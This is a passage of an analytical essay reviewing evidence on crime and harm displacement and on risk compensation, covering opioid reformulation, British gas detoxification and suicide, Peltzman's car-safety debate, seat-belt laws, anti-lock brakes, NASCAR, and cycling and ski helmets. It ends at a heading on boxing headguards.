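Evans and colleagues found that combined heroin and opioid deaths did not fall. A heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pills prevented. Measured by deaths, this is total displacement, which the crime reviews rarely found. A minority of users switching to heroin could have accounted for all the replacement deaths, because street heroin varies in strength and can be more dangerous than a pill of known dose.

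The two studies give good evidence that the new pills caused some switching, because they combine the timing with differences between places. It is harder to say how much of the heroin epidemic the pills caused. In the published paper, Alpert and colleagues attribute the epidemic "largely" to the reformulation, whereas in an earlier version they attributed "a substantial share" of the increase in heroin deaths to it. Heroin also became easier to get in many places during those years. If this happened mainly in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, some of the deaths would have happened anyway.

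The studies also measured the effect on people already using opioids. In an American Economic Association article, Alpert cautioned that the new pills might lead fewer people to start misusing opioids, a benefit that would appear only later. Overdose deaths kept rising for years, so any such benefit was too small to reverse the trend.

Payment cards show a similar shift with less at stake. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, so counterfeit cards become difficult to use in shops, but it gives no protection when a buyer types the card number into a website. After banks introduced chips, in Britain in the mid-2000s and in the United States about a decade later, counterfeit fraud in shops fell and online fraud grew. Fraudsters had the same aim and could still use stolen numbers online, so displacement is a reasonable explanation for part of the growth. But online shopping was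 also expanding quickly, and would have brought more fraud even without the chips. These national trends are much weaker evidence than the comparisons between states in the opioid research.

### Household gas in Britain

Between 1963 and 1975, annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide rose in most other European countries. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, attribute the fall to the gradual removal of carbon monoxide from the public gas supply. Domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of suicides at the start of the period and almost none by the end.

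Their figures give a rough idea of how much displacement could have occurred. Forty percent of the 1963 total is about 2,290 deaths. The total fell by 2,021, so suicides by all other means must have risen by roughly 270. If the change in the gas supply caused all of those extra deaths, displacement undid about 12 percent of the gain.

The true share could be higher or lower, depending on what would have happened otherwise. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, studied 1960 to 1971 and also concluded that the change in the gas probably caused the decline. He found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups, and that in certain age and sex groups the increase seemed to compensate for the fall in gas suicides. Some of this increase may have been displacement, but it may also have had an unrelated cause. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment,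 and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, report that suicides not involving domestic gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. Unemployment is only a possible explanation, because any two numbers that both rise over 25 years will correlate, whatever the reason.

Making the gas safe had a smaller effect on total suicides in Scotland and the Netherlands than in England and Wales. A general increase in suicide there may have hidden the benefit, but the figures do not rule out displacement. Clarke and Mayhew therefore slightly overstate their case when they treat the British experience as proof that blocking an opportunity for a deeply motivated act does not lead to displacement. Some displacement may well have occurred, but there is strong evidence that the change saved many lives across England and Wales as a whole.

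### Five conditions for displacement

The first condition for displacement is a close substitute that takes little money or effort. Heroin was such a substitute for people who had misused OxyContin, as were websites for card fraudsters. The gas case supports the condition by contrast, since most of the deaths did not recur in another form. A substitute has to serve the same purpose, which is why Mayhew and colleagues distinguished "specific" displacement, to a similar offense, from "general" displacement, to a very different one. They expected a youth who could no longer take a car to get home to look for an older car rather than start robbing people for the bus fare.

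The line between similar and different offenses is not always clear. CREST found one study in which vehicle theft, robbery, bicycle theft and theft from the person all rose after residents installed burglary security devices. A burglar who wants cash can get it in several ways, so the crimes an offender might switch to depend on what he wants as well as what he used to do.

The second condition is a strong motive that lasts. People who are dependent on opioids feel the need again within a day, and a dealer in stolen parts has customers every week. Much car theft is more casual. When Britain began requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets in June 1973, thieves without helmets became conspicuous. Thefts of two-wheelers in London fell by 24 percent in a year, from 5,280 to 3,997, but thefts of other vehicles rose by 35 percent, so some thieves may have switched. West Germany gives clearer evidence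 against switching. Its helmet law preceded a steep fall in moped and motorcycle theft during the 1980s, and Webb found no sign of a move back to cars.

British figures on recovered cars also fit this condition. As steering locks became more common, a growing share of stolen cars were never recovered. This suggests that the locks discouraged joyriders more than professional thieves, although insurance fraud by owners could produce the same pattern. The gas case suggests that a motive's persistence matters more than its strength, because the motive for suicide can be extremely strong, but a suicidal crisis often passes, and a person who survives it may not try again. The results from Bogotá fit too, if the best estimates are right that patrols pushed theft into nearby streets while violence fell.

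The third condition is visibility, and the main evidence for it is a single comparison of Lojack in the United States and Mexico. In every other case here, the people affected could quickly discover that the old route was closed. The bus cameras in the north of England are consistent with the condition, but the operator never tried the same scheme with clearly marked buses, so there is nothing to compare them with. The reasoning behind the condition is strong, because a thief can only avoid protected cars if he can recognize them. The size of the effect is less certain, because it depends on two studies in countries that differed in other ways.

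The fourth condition is partial coverage, which leaves similar targets unprotected. The London samples support it, and so does Mexico, where the unprotected Fords were across a state border. The claim that covering everything prevents displacement depends on West Germany, where the corrected figures are much less impressive than the original ones. They also show how hard it is to say what "everything" includes, since the German law covered all cars but a teenager who wanted a ride could take a moped.

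Hidden trackers can prevent theft even when few cars have them. When roughly one car in 50 had one, American thieves seem to have stolen fewer cars of every kind. If stickers had marked those cars, thieves could have avoided them and stolen others instead.

The fifth condition is that offenders know the limits of the protection. They can see that a protection exists without knowing its limits, as the Mexican program shows. Thieves knew which new Fords came with Lojack, but the free service lasted only a year, and only about 60 percent of owners paid to continue it. Nobody could tell from the outside who had paid. Thefts were 51 percent lower in a car's first year and still 44 percent lower in its second. Gonzalez-Navarro notes that thieves may not have known the service could lapse, or may have been deterred almost as much by a 60 percent chance of a tracker as by a certain one.

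Evidence from policing also supports this condition. It comes from Jersey City, where offenders did not know the operation's limits, and from patrols that offenders thought were temporary. Several cases now support the condition, but none of these researchers tested it directly by varying what offenders knew while keeping the protection the same.

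## Do drivers take more risks in safer cars?

Drivers take more risks in some safer cars, but this usually offsets only part of the safety gain. The effect is clearest with better brakes. Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and cornered more sharply than colleagues without them, and crashed about as often. Seat belts have had a much weaker effect on driving. Laws that make people wear them have reduced deaths among car occupants, and the best American studies find no consistent rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Later research does not support the claim that started the debate, which was that riskier driving had canceled the whole benefit of American car-safety rules.

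### Peltzman's prediction

The first national safety rules for American cars date from 1966. Manufacturers had to fit seat belts, padded dashboards, stronger windshields and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The rules did not require anyone to wear the belts, and no state did until New York in December 1984.

To judge the rules, Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without them. He used data from the years before the rules, starting in 1947, to estimate how the death rate varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers, the cost of an accident and a general trend over time. He then used those relationships to predict deaths in the years after the rules, up to 1972. If the rules had worked, fewer people would have died than he predicted. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chris Strong, Peltzman recalls that his research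 assistant made this comparison and found no benefit.

Peltzman also found that crashes damaging only property increased and that deaths shifted from drivers to pedestrians. He concluded that the new equipment made each crash less deadly but that drivers had more crashes. Accounts differ on whether fewer drivers died. In the interview, Peltzman says the number of drivers killed did not change. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, an essay by the economist Randall Kroszner, describes some evidence that fewer drivers died but more pedestrians and cyclists did, so the total stayed the same.

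The whole argument depends on the model's prediction of how many people would have died without the rules, because a modest error in it can hide a worthwhile benefit. Suppose the model predicted 50 deaths for every billion miles driven, and 50 people died. The rules would appear useless. But if the correct prediction was 55, the rules prevented 9 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

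### Replies to Peltzman

Early critics focused on this weakness. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published together with his reply, reports that an attempt to reconstruct his equations found them unstable, and so a poor basis for predicting deaths. Some of his explanatory factors also overlapped, and he had left out others that mattered. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had used overall death rates that mixed different kinds of vehicles. More motorcycling, for example, adds deaths that dashboard rules could not prevent. When Robertson allowed for motorcycles and removed measures he thought misleading, the same model indicated that regulation had saved lives.

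Robertson then tried a different method in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981). Using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, he estimated that about 37,000 more people would have died in those years without the federal standards. Cars that met the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of the shift that Peltzman reported. Robertson adjusted for the age and type of vehicle, but his estimate could still be biased if people who drive newer cars also drive differently.

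*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) stayed closer to Peltzman's approach. It extended the period to 1981 and added factors he had omitted, including the average weight of cars and the shares of miles driven on rural roads and by trucks. It found some sign that regulation had increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but the increase was much too small to cancel the fall in deaths inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offset.

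Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of drivers' response. That fairly describes much of the debate, but it concedes a lot, because his original estimate implied that the rules had saved no lives on balance, while Crandall and Graham's implied that they were well worth having.

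### Seat-belt laws

A seat belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 40 to 50 percent. It doesn't protect pedestrians, so researchers can use pedestrian deaths to test for risk compensation. If more pedestrians die after a seat-belt law takes effect, and nothing else has changed, drivers have probably become less careful.

Several early studies found that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose after seat-belt laws took effect. Britain made wearing front seat belts compulsory on January 31, 1983. Harvey and Durbin, whose work Vrolix summarizes, estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent after the law, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes for the increases. In the United States, the economists William Evans and John Graham found that belt laws reduced deaths among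 car occupants by about 8 percent. In states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason, deaths rose by 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists.

Even if the laws caused those increases, they prevented many more deaths than they caused. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) reports that roughly 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. An 8 percent fall in occupant deaths is 2,800 fewer deaths, and a 10 percent rise in deaths among other people is 500 more. On these rough figures, the added deaths offset 18 percent of the lives saved.

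Cohen and Einav also gave a reason to doubt some of the evidence for compensation. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, such as in bad weather, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. A researcher who compares the two may wrongly conclude that belts lead to careless driving. To avoid this, Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use caused by the laws, which came into force at different times. Their data covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. A law increased belt use by about 22 percentage points if the police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and by about 11 points if they could not.

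Greater belt use reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of the earlier findings of compensation, but those findings disappeared once they corrected for the effect of danger on belt use. The correction does not rule out every earlier finding, because Evans and Graham compared states with and without laws and did not use data on belt use.

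*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the 2003 results for the laws and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let the police stop unbelted drivers reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Weaker laws had a smaller effect, which depended on the statistical method. In the main analysis, neither kind of law had a detectable effect on deaths among people outside cars. Some alternative analyses did show an increase in these deaths. For example, in three of the four versions that gave populous states more weight, changing from a weak law to a strong one was associated with a rise. A small offset is therefore possible, but a full one is very unlikely.

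Experiments with individual drivers have produced mixed results. In a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller, volunteers who first drove without a belt drove faster after putting one on. On a Dutch highway, Janssen found that people who did not normally wear belts drove faster when he made them wear one, and in a follow-up they also tended to drive closer to the car in front. But in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans cites a test-track study that found no consistent change in speed, and field studies in which drivers forced to wear belts behaved no differently. The Dutch results suggest that some new wearers speed up, though they can still be much safer than if they drove slightly slower without a belt.

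### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer and can usually stop sooner on a wet road. They performed well in track tests. An analysis of past German crashes predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent, if people drove as before.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested that condition with a fleet of Munich taxis, some with anti-lock brakes and some without, but otherwise identical. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that chance determined which drivers got which cars. This is a great advantage over studies of private owners, because both cautious people and people who intend to drive fast might pay extra for better brakes. The researchers collected crash records from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and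 1986.

The drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and left themselves a shorter view of the road ahead. They braked very hard more often and caused more "traffic conflicts," situations in which someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do in certain conditions.

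The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more crashes than the others, but the difference was small enough to be chance. They had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others. In another year of company records, the two groups again had similar crash rates, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed more often on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

This is unusually good evidence of risk compensation, because the researchers observed the riskier driving instead of inferring it from deaths. It is weaker evidence that drivers cancel the whole benefit. A taxi fleet has few severe crashes, so a real reduction of 10 or 15 percent would be hard to detect. According to Evans, the crashes that the drivers' behavior seemed to cause were less severe than those the brakes prevented, which would leave a net benefit. But the later year of records showed no difference in severity.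 Taxi drivers also drive all day, so they may learn faster than other people what their brakes can do.

Other studies found similar behavior. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road to the airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by an average of 2.2 seconds, and those without by 2.8 seconds. At 90 kilometers an hour, those gaps are 55 and 70 meters. In Canada, Grant and Smiley showed some of their 81 volunteers how much control anti-lock brakes gave them, and these drivers then took a curve faster than the rest.

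Crash statistics are harder to interpret. Evans and Gerrish used records from five American states and found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the car in front but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in rear impacts could happen without any extra risk-taking, because a car that stops quickly gives an ordinary car behind it less room to stop. On dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 percent more likely to hit a moving car ahead, which better braking alone cannot explain.

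Farmer and colleagues found that after General Motors made antilock brakes standard on certain models, those cars were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. Crashes that killed the cars' own occupants increased by 24 percent, particularly rollovers and crashes in which the car left the road. Peltzman described the opposite pattern. Riskier driving may have contributed, but antilock brakes also let drivers steer while braking hard, so some may have swerved off the road.

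### What Evans's formula measures

Evans's formula, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the expected change, puts all these results on one scale. If engineers expect a measure to cut deaths by 10 percent and deaths fall by 6 percent, f is −0.4. At −1, deaths would not fall, and at −1.5 they would rise by 5 percent. With an f of 0.2, deaths would fall by 12 percent, because people had become more careful.

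Values of f below −1 are unusual, and they can have causes other than recklessness. In Israel, traffic engineers made the green light blink for its last two or three seconds to warn drivers that it was about to change, and crashes increased. Some drivers seem to have decided early to go through, then changed their minds and been hit from behind. f may have been above zero in 1974, when the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Crash and death rates appear to have fallen even on roads where the limit had not changed, much like a diffusion of benefits. But the new limit was a response to a fuel shortage that disrupted driving in many other ways.

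The formula also works for changes that make driving more dangerous. Evans calculated that a driver was 2.35 times as likely to be seriously injured or killed in a crash between two small cars as in a crash between two large ones. But per registered car, crashes between small cars produced 30 percent fewer of these injuries and deaths. The expected change in harm is +135 percent and the actual change is −30 percent, so f is about −1.2. Drivers of small cars seem to have more than made up for the added danger. This may be partly because they drove fewer miles, which a rate per registered car does not adjust for.

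An estimate of f depends as much on the engineering prediction as on what drivers do. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising American belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. If the government's figure is the expected change, f is between −0.73 and −0.46, which looks like heavy compensation. Evans puts f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2. His prediction takes into account that the people most likely to crash are often the last to start wearing belts, so a law protects them least. The government may have expected too much. Without a rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, there is little reason to blame the shortfall on worse driving.

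### Wilde's thermostat and Adams's objections

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis implies an f close to −1 in the long run for any measure that doesn't change how much risk drivers will accept. He wanted governments to reduce road deaths by lowering the risk that people will accept, for example by rewarding drivers who avoid crashes.

Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries immediately fell sharply, then returned to their previous level within about a year. Drivers apparently felt in danger and took great care until they got used to the change. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived risk, but it doesn't show that they cancel the benefit of lasting safety improvements by taking more risks, because driving on the right is not inherently safer or more dangerous than driving on the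 left. Almost any theory would predict a return to the old rate once the novelty wore off.

The theory is also hard to test. The road-safety researcher Rune Elvik, whose criticism Vrolix reports, pointed out that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their accepted level of risk or how to measure it. If deaths fall after a safety measure, a supporter can always say that people had become less willing to accept risk. Seat-belt laws are a serious problem for the theory. William Evans and John Graham found that the laws reduced occupant deaths by about as much as engineers expected, and that no rise in other deaths came close to canceling the benefit.

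The British geographer John Adams accepts much of Wilde's theory and is the best-known opponent of seat-belt laws. In *Myth Inflation*, Adams (2008) attacked a government claim that the British law had saved 60,000 lives in 25 years, or 2,400 a year. In 1985 the government had put the figure at 200 a year. He also cited the Isles Report, an internal study from 1981 that the transport department never published. The report found that injuries had increased among people outside cars in eight European countries with belt laws, and predicted that a British law would cause 11 percent more pedestrian injuries.

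Adams had his own supporting evidence from comparing vehicles that the British law covered with vehicles it did not. The covered vehicles accounted for a larger proportion of the fatal crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Shannon and Szatmari adjusted his figures for the distance people drove, which removed part of the increase. Dulisse then argued that both analyses had underestimated the effect, and that the British data fit a rise of 7 to 13 percent in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. Because pedestrians made up a larger share of road deaths in Britain than in the United States, the same percentage increase would have done more harm in Britain.

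Adams is right to distrust an estimate of lives saved that grew twelvefold, and he may be right that some of the danger moved to pedestrians. But the law could have saved lives even though the estimate was exaggerated, and the 23 percent fall in casualties among British drivers is hard to reconcile with his view that the law's success is a myth. In 2007 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, told readers not to believe critics like Adams until they produced credible evidence. Adams replied that he had been publishing peer-reviewed evidence since 1982. Both sides overstated their case, since Adams had some evidence of risk compensation and the institute had much better evidence that seat belts save lives.

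Adams also supports "shared space," an approach to street design that uses risk compensation to make people safer. The Dutch engineer Hans Monderman removed most of the traffic lights, barriers and road markings from streets in Friesland, so that drivers and pedestrians had to watch each other. A street that feels less safe may make people more careful, and the approach can work even if Wilde is wrong that people compensate completely for changes in risk.

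### When the car does part of the driving

Unlike better brakes, adaptive cruise control gives the driver less to do. It keeps a chosen speed and slows the car to hold a set distance from the car ahead. In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, drivers using it went faster and sometimes got closer to the car in front. Rudin-Brown and Parker tested 18 drivers on a closed track and asked them to brake when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. With adaptive cruise control, the drivers reacted more slowly and responded within a safe time about a third less often. The effect was strongest among people who scored high on a test of thrill-seeking.

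Drivers had the most trouble in situations that adaptive cruise control could not handle. Early versions did not detect stationary objects, and in a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers using one ran into a stationary line of traffic more often than drivers without it. They knew about the limitation but seem to have expected the car to stop. When Stanton and colleagues made the system fail, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car in front. This differs from the taxi drivers' response, since a driver who speeds up because her brakes are good has accepted some extra risk, but one who expects the car to stop by itself may not realize there is any.

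Newer partial automation also steers to keep the car in its lane, although the driver still has to watch the road. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published two studies of how people use it. In one, Volvo drivers were more likely to do other things, such as look at a phone, when the system was on. In the other, 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for a month. They learned when the car's attention warnings would come and how to satisfy them, and did other things in between.

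The institute and its partner organization also examined crash records for Nissan and BMW cars that year. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, whereas automatic emergency braking clearly does. Driver distraction may have offset a real safety benefit. But the systems may also have had little benefit to begin with, since people mostly use them on highways, where crashes are relatively rare, and most of these cars already had emergency braking. Crash records alone cannot show which explanation is right.

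### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture to injury researchers in 2000, James Hedlund named four conditions for predicting whether people will compensate for a safety measure. People must notice the measure, it must affect them, they must have a motive to change their behavior, and they must be free to change it.

The first condition explains why hidden protection leads to so little risk compensation. Few people know whether their car doors contain steel beams for side impacts, so the beams are unlikely to make them drive faster. But noticing a measure is not enough to make drivers compensate. They can feel a seat belt throughout every trip, yet the evidence that they compensate for it is much weaker than for brakes.

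Hedlund's second condition helps explain the difference. A measure can affect people by making the task physically easier, by changing their attitude or by making them feel safer. Better brakes change how the car responds every time the driver slows down. A belt or an airbag matters only in a crash, so on most trips the driver sees no evidence that it works. Lund and O'Neill therefore expected more compensation for measures that prevent crashes than for those that make crashes less harmful, and most of the studies that Vrolix reviews fit this pattern. Airbags are a partial exception, because Peterson and colleagues found that injury claims rose after some models got them, but only in two of the four year-to-year comparisons.

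Drivers may take more risks to save time, enjoy the drive or answer a message. The motive was probably strong in Munich, where a taxi driver who finishes one trip sooner can start another. But a motive is easy to suggest after the fact, and Hedlund's conditions do not indicate how much of the safety gain people will offset by taking more risks.

Of the conditions for risk compensation, authorities can most directly influence how free drivers are to change their behavior. Drivers choose their own speed and following distance from moment to moment, and the police enforce most traffic laws loosely. If a taxi company limited its cars' speed, its drivers could not use better brakes to go faster, but they could still follow too closely or stop paying attention.

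## Do athletes take more risks when they are better protected?

Racing drivers take more risks when their cars become safer, but the extra crashes usually undo only part of the gain in safety. Researchers have found little sign that helmets make recreational cyclists or skiers more reckless. Amateur boxers seem to have fought more defensively after their sport banned headguards, although they also suffered many more cuts. Competition probably explains some of the difference between racing and recreation, but the evidence does not show how much.

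### Stock-car racing

Stock-car racing avoids several problems that make road statistics hard to interpret. In races run by NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing body, the cars are similar, the accident records are public, and every driver must wear safety equipment. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel said this made it possible to see how the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather, respond to safer cars.

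Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers take more risks when their cars are safer. They used race and accident data from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Total injuries still fell, according to a passage quoted in Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010).

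That is a modest offset. Suppose a safer car cuts the chance of injury in each crash by 10 percent, but 2 percent more reckless driving causes 2 percent more crashes. Injuries then fall by 8.2 percent instead of 10 (0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918), so the extra recklessness cancels 18 percent of the expected gain.

Sobel and Nesbit also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that they had more accidents as their cars became safer. This makes it less likely that the overall pattern was due only to more reckless drivers joining the sport. But the five were also getting older, which could have affected how often they crashed.

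Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports his estimate that a 10 percent improvement in safety increased recklessness by as much as 3.8 percent. On the same assumptions as before, the added recklessness would offset at most about a third of the safety improvement.

The largest change in this period came in 2001, after the star driver Dale Earnhardt died in the Daytona 500 that February. NASCAR made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint, which keeps the head from snapping forward in a crash. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) used data on individual races to study a major safety rule as a natural experiment. Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) notes that these data covered the introduction of the restraint, which came too late for Sobel and Nesbit's study. Accidents per race increased,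 but the restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury," according to a passage quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*.

The restraint probably wasn't solely responsible. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* also lists energy-absorbing track walls, introduced from 2002, and a 2003 rule that lets one driver regain a lap when a crash interrupts the race. The walls must have prevented some injuries, and the rule could have changed how people drove. Maness estimated that the restraint, the walls and a redesigned car together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6 percent.

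Still, drivers were clearly safer overall. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reports that accidents were more common than five years earlier, but that injuries had fallen and nobody had died in 3,000 crashes. The more injuries equipment prevents, the more crashes would have to increase to cancel its benefit. An 11 percent rise would be enough if the equipment prevented 10 percent of the serious injuries that crashes would otherwise cause, but crashes would have to increase tenfold if it prevented 90 percent.

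People outside the cars do not share this gain. Pope and Tollison found that the safety rule increased the risk to spectators and pit crews, the mechanics who service cars during a race. A driver's neck restraint does not protect a mechanic from a sliding car, so additional crashes put the mechanic in more danger. Peltzman expected a similar shift of risk from drivers to pedestrians. The shift is more credible in racing because the rise in crashes is better established there.

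### What a race rewards

In a race, one driver can gain a place only if another loses it. If all the drivers get better neck restraints and most start squeezing through narrower gaps, a driver who carries on as before is safer than he used to be but falls behind. So he has a reason to use some of his new safety margin, even if he would have preferred to keep it. By contrast, a commuter who buys a safer car and drives no faster loses nothing to her neighbors.

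Racing also limits how much risk is worth taking. A driver who wrecks his car usually loses the race, and his team has to repair the damage. Safer equipment can spare him from injury but not from these losses. This may be why the offset in NASCAR is fairly small, even though drivers are paid to take risks.

Some people in the sport noticed the change. In 2006, after several wrecks, Geoff Smith, the president of Roush Racing, complained of "an undeserved complacency that's creeping into the racing," as quoted by Econlib. His drivers had lost out in those wrecks, so he was not a neutral witness.

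Organizers don't necessarily want fewer crashes. Sobel and Nesbit pointed out that some fans enjoy crashes but don't want anyone hurt, so more accidents with fewer injuries could be good for business. ABC News' *The New NASCAR* (2010) reports that when NASCAR's president, Mike Helton, announced changes for the 2010 season, he told reporters, "If you ain't rubbing, you ain't racing," referring to contact between cars. If the changes encouraged contact, some of the later wrecks in Maness's data may have resulted more from the rules of racing than from safer cars.

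Formula One seems to have had a much larger offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that from 1963 to 1973, safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged, which is a full offset. Formula One held only about a dozen championship races a year then, so the estimate may be imprecise. But if it is even roughly right, competition alone cannot determine how much drivers compensate, because drivers in both sports were racing to win.

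### Bicycle helmets

Opponents of helmet laws argue that helmets make even cyclists who aren't competing ride less carefully. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies of the question. Eighteen did not support a link between helmets and riskier behavior, three had mixed results, and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than people without helmets.

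This count makes the case against risk compensation look stronger than it is, because most of the studies could not have detected it. Sixteen relied on surveys or crash records and mostly compared people who wore helmets with people who did not. In a survey of 112,843 schoolchildren, those who cycled without helmets scored 31.5 percent higher on a scale that covered smoking, drinking, skipping school and bullying. Wearing a helmet does not make a child bully less, so better-behaved children are probably more willing to wear one. This self-selection can hide risk compensation, because a cautious cyclist may speed up a little after buying a helmet and still ride more slowly than a reckless cyclist without one.

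The two supportive studies also have problems, and both came from the same British laboratory. In the first, the psychologist Ian Walker rode a bicycle and measured how much room drivers gave him when they overtook. They came closer when he wore a helmet. But a reanalysis found that the difference appeared only when drivers were more than two meters away, and the study did not test whether cyclists take more risks.

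In the second study, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer task that involved inflating a balloon. A helmet offers no protection in such a task, so the effect, if real, comes from a vague association with safety and may not carry over to cycling in traffic.

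Three Norwegian experiments are more informative because the same people rode with and without a helmet. In one, 35 cyclists rode 400 meters downhill in Oslo. Those who used their own helmets rode more slowly without them, while people who did not usually wear a helmet rode at about the same speed either way. Another experiment, with 27 cyclists, had similar results. The Norwegian researchers took these results as support for risk compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted both experiments against it. They argued that the theory predicts riskier behavior when someone puts a helmet on, and that slowing down after taking one off is not evidence of such an effect.

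Their rule is too strict, because regular wearers may have sped up years before, when they first got used to a helmet. But these cyclists may also have slowed down only because riding without a familiar helmet felt strange. The third experiment, published in 2018, helps decide between these explanations. The researchers gave people who did not routinely wear helmets time to get used to them, and randomized whether each person rode first with or without one. Even so, the cyclists did not ride more slowly without a helmet. This is the best evidence that helmets do not make new wearers ride faster, although speed is only one way to take a risk.

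A helmet law also reduces self-selection, because it puts helmets on people who would not have chosen them. In New South Wales, Australia, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25 percent in 1990 to 77 percent in 1991, after a law took effect. The share of cyclists who obeyed traffic rules increased slightly. Esmaeilikia and colleagues left this study out of their count because it had not been peer-reviewed. The result is still useful, though some of the less law-abiding cyclists may have given up cycling rather than wear a helmet.

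### Ski helmets

In *Factors Associated with the Perception of Speed among Recreational Skiers*, Brunner, Ruedl and colleagues (2015) used a radar gun to measure the speeds of 416 adults on four slopes, then stopped them to ask about their habits. Skiers with helmets averaged 49.3 kilometers an hour and those without averaged 46.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-described risk takers averaged 54.0, compared with 46.3 for those who called themselves cautious.

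Brunner and colleagues say their result casts doubt on risk compensation. It rules out a very large effect, but by a rough calculation from their averages, the true difference in speed could be anything from zero to about 5 kilometers an hour. Self-selection may matter less here than in cycling, since an earlier analysis by Ruedl and colleagues, cited in *Association of personal and equipment-related factors on ACL injury risk*, found no link between wearing a helmet and describing oneself as a risk taker. That analysis probably drew on the same skiers, so it should not count as independent support.

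Injury records suggest that ski helmets are worth wearing. *Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury* cites a study by Shealy and colleagues, which found that helmet use rose from 8 to 84 percent between the 1995–96 and 2011–12 seasons, while head injuries fell by 62 percent and potentially severe ones by 67 percent. Other changes in skiing may have contributed to the decline. Changes in reporting probably don't explain it, because growing concern about concussion would have led people to report more head injuries.

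*Protections in the Recreational Practice of Ski and Snowboard*, a Spanish study, attributes the lack of decline in the injury rate to risky behavior or to skiers' excessive faith in their helmets. But head injuries make up at most about 20 percent of injuries on ski slopes. Even a 62 percent drop in head injuries would reduce total injuries by at most about 12 percent, which other changes could easily hide. The overall rate could therefore stay level even if nobody skied more dangerously.

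### Boxing with and without headguards

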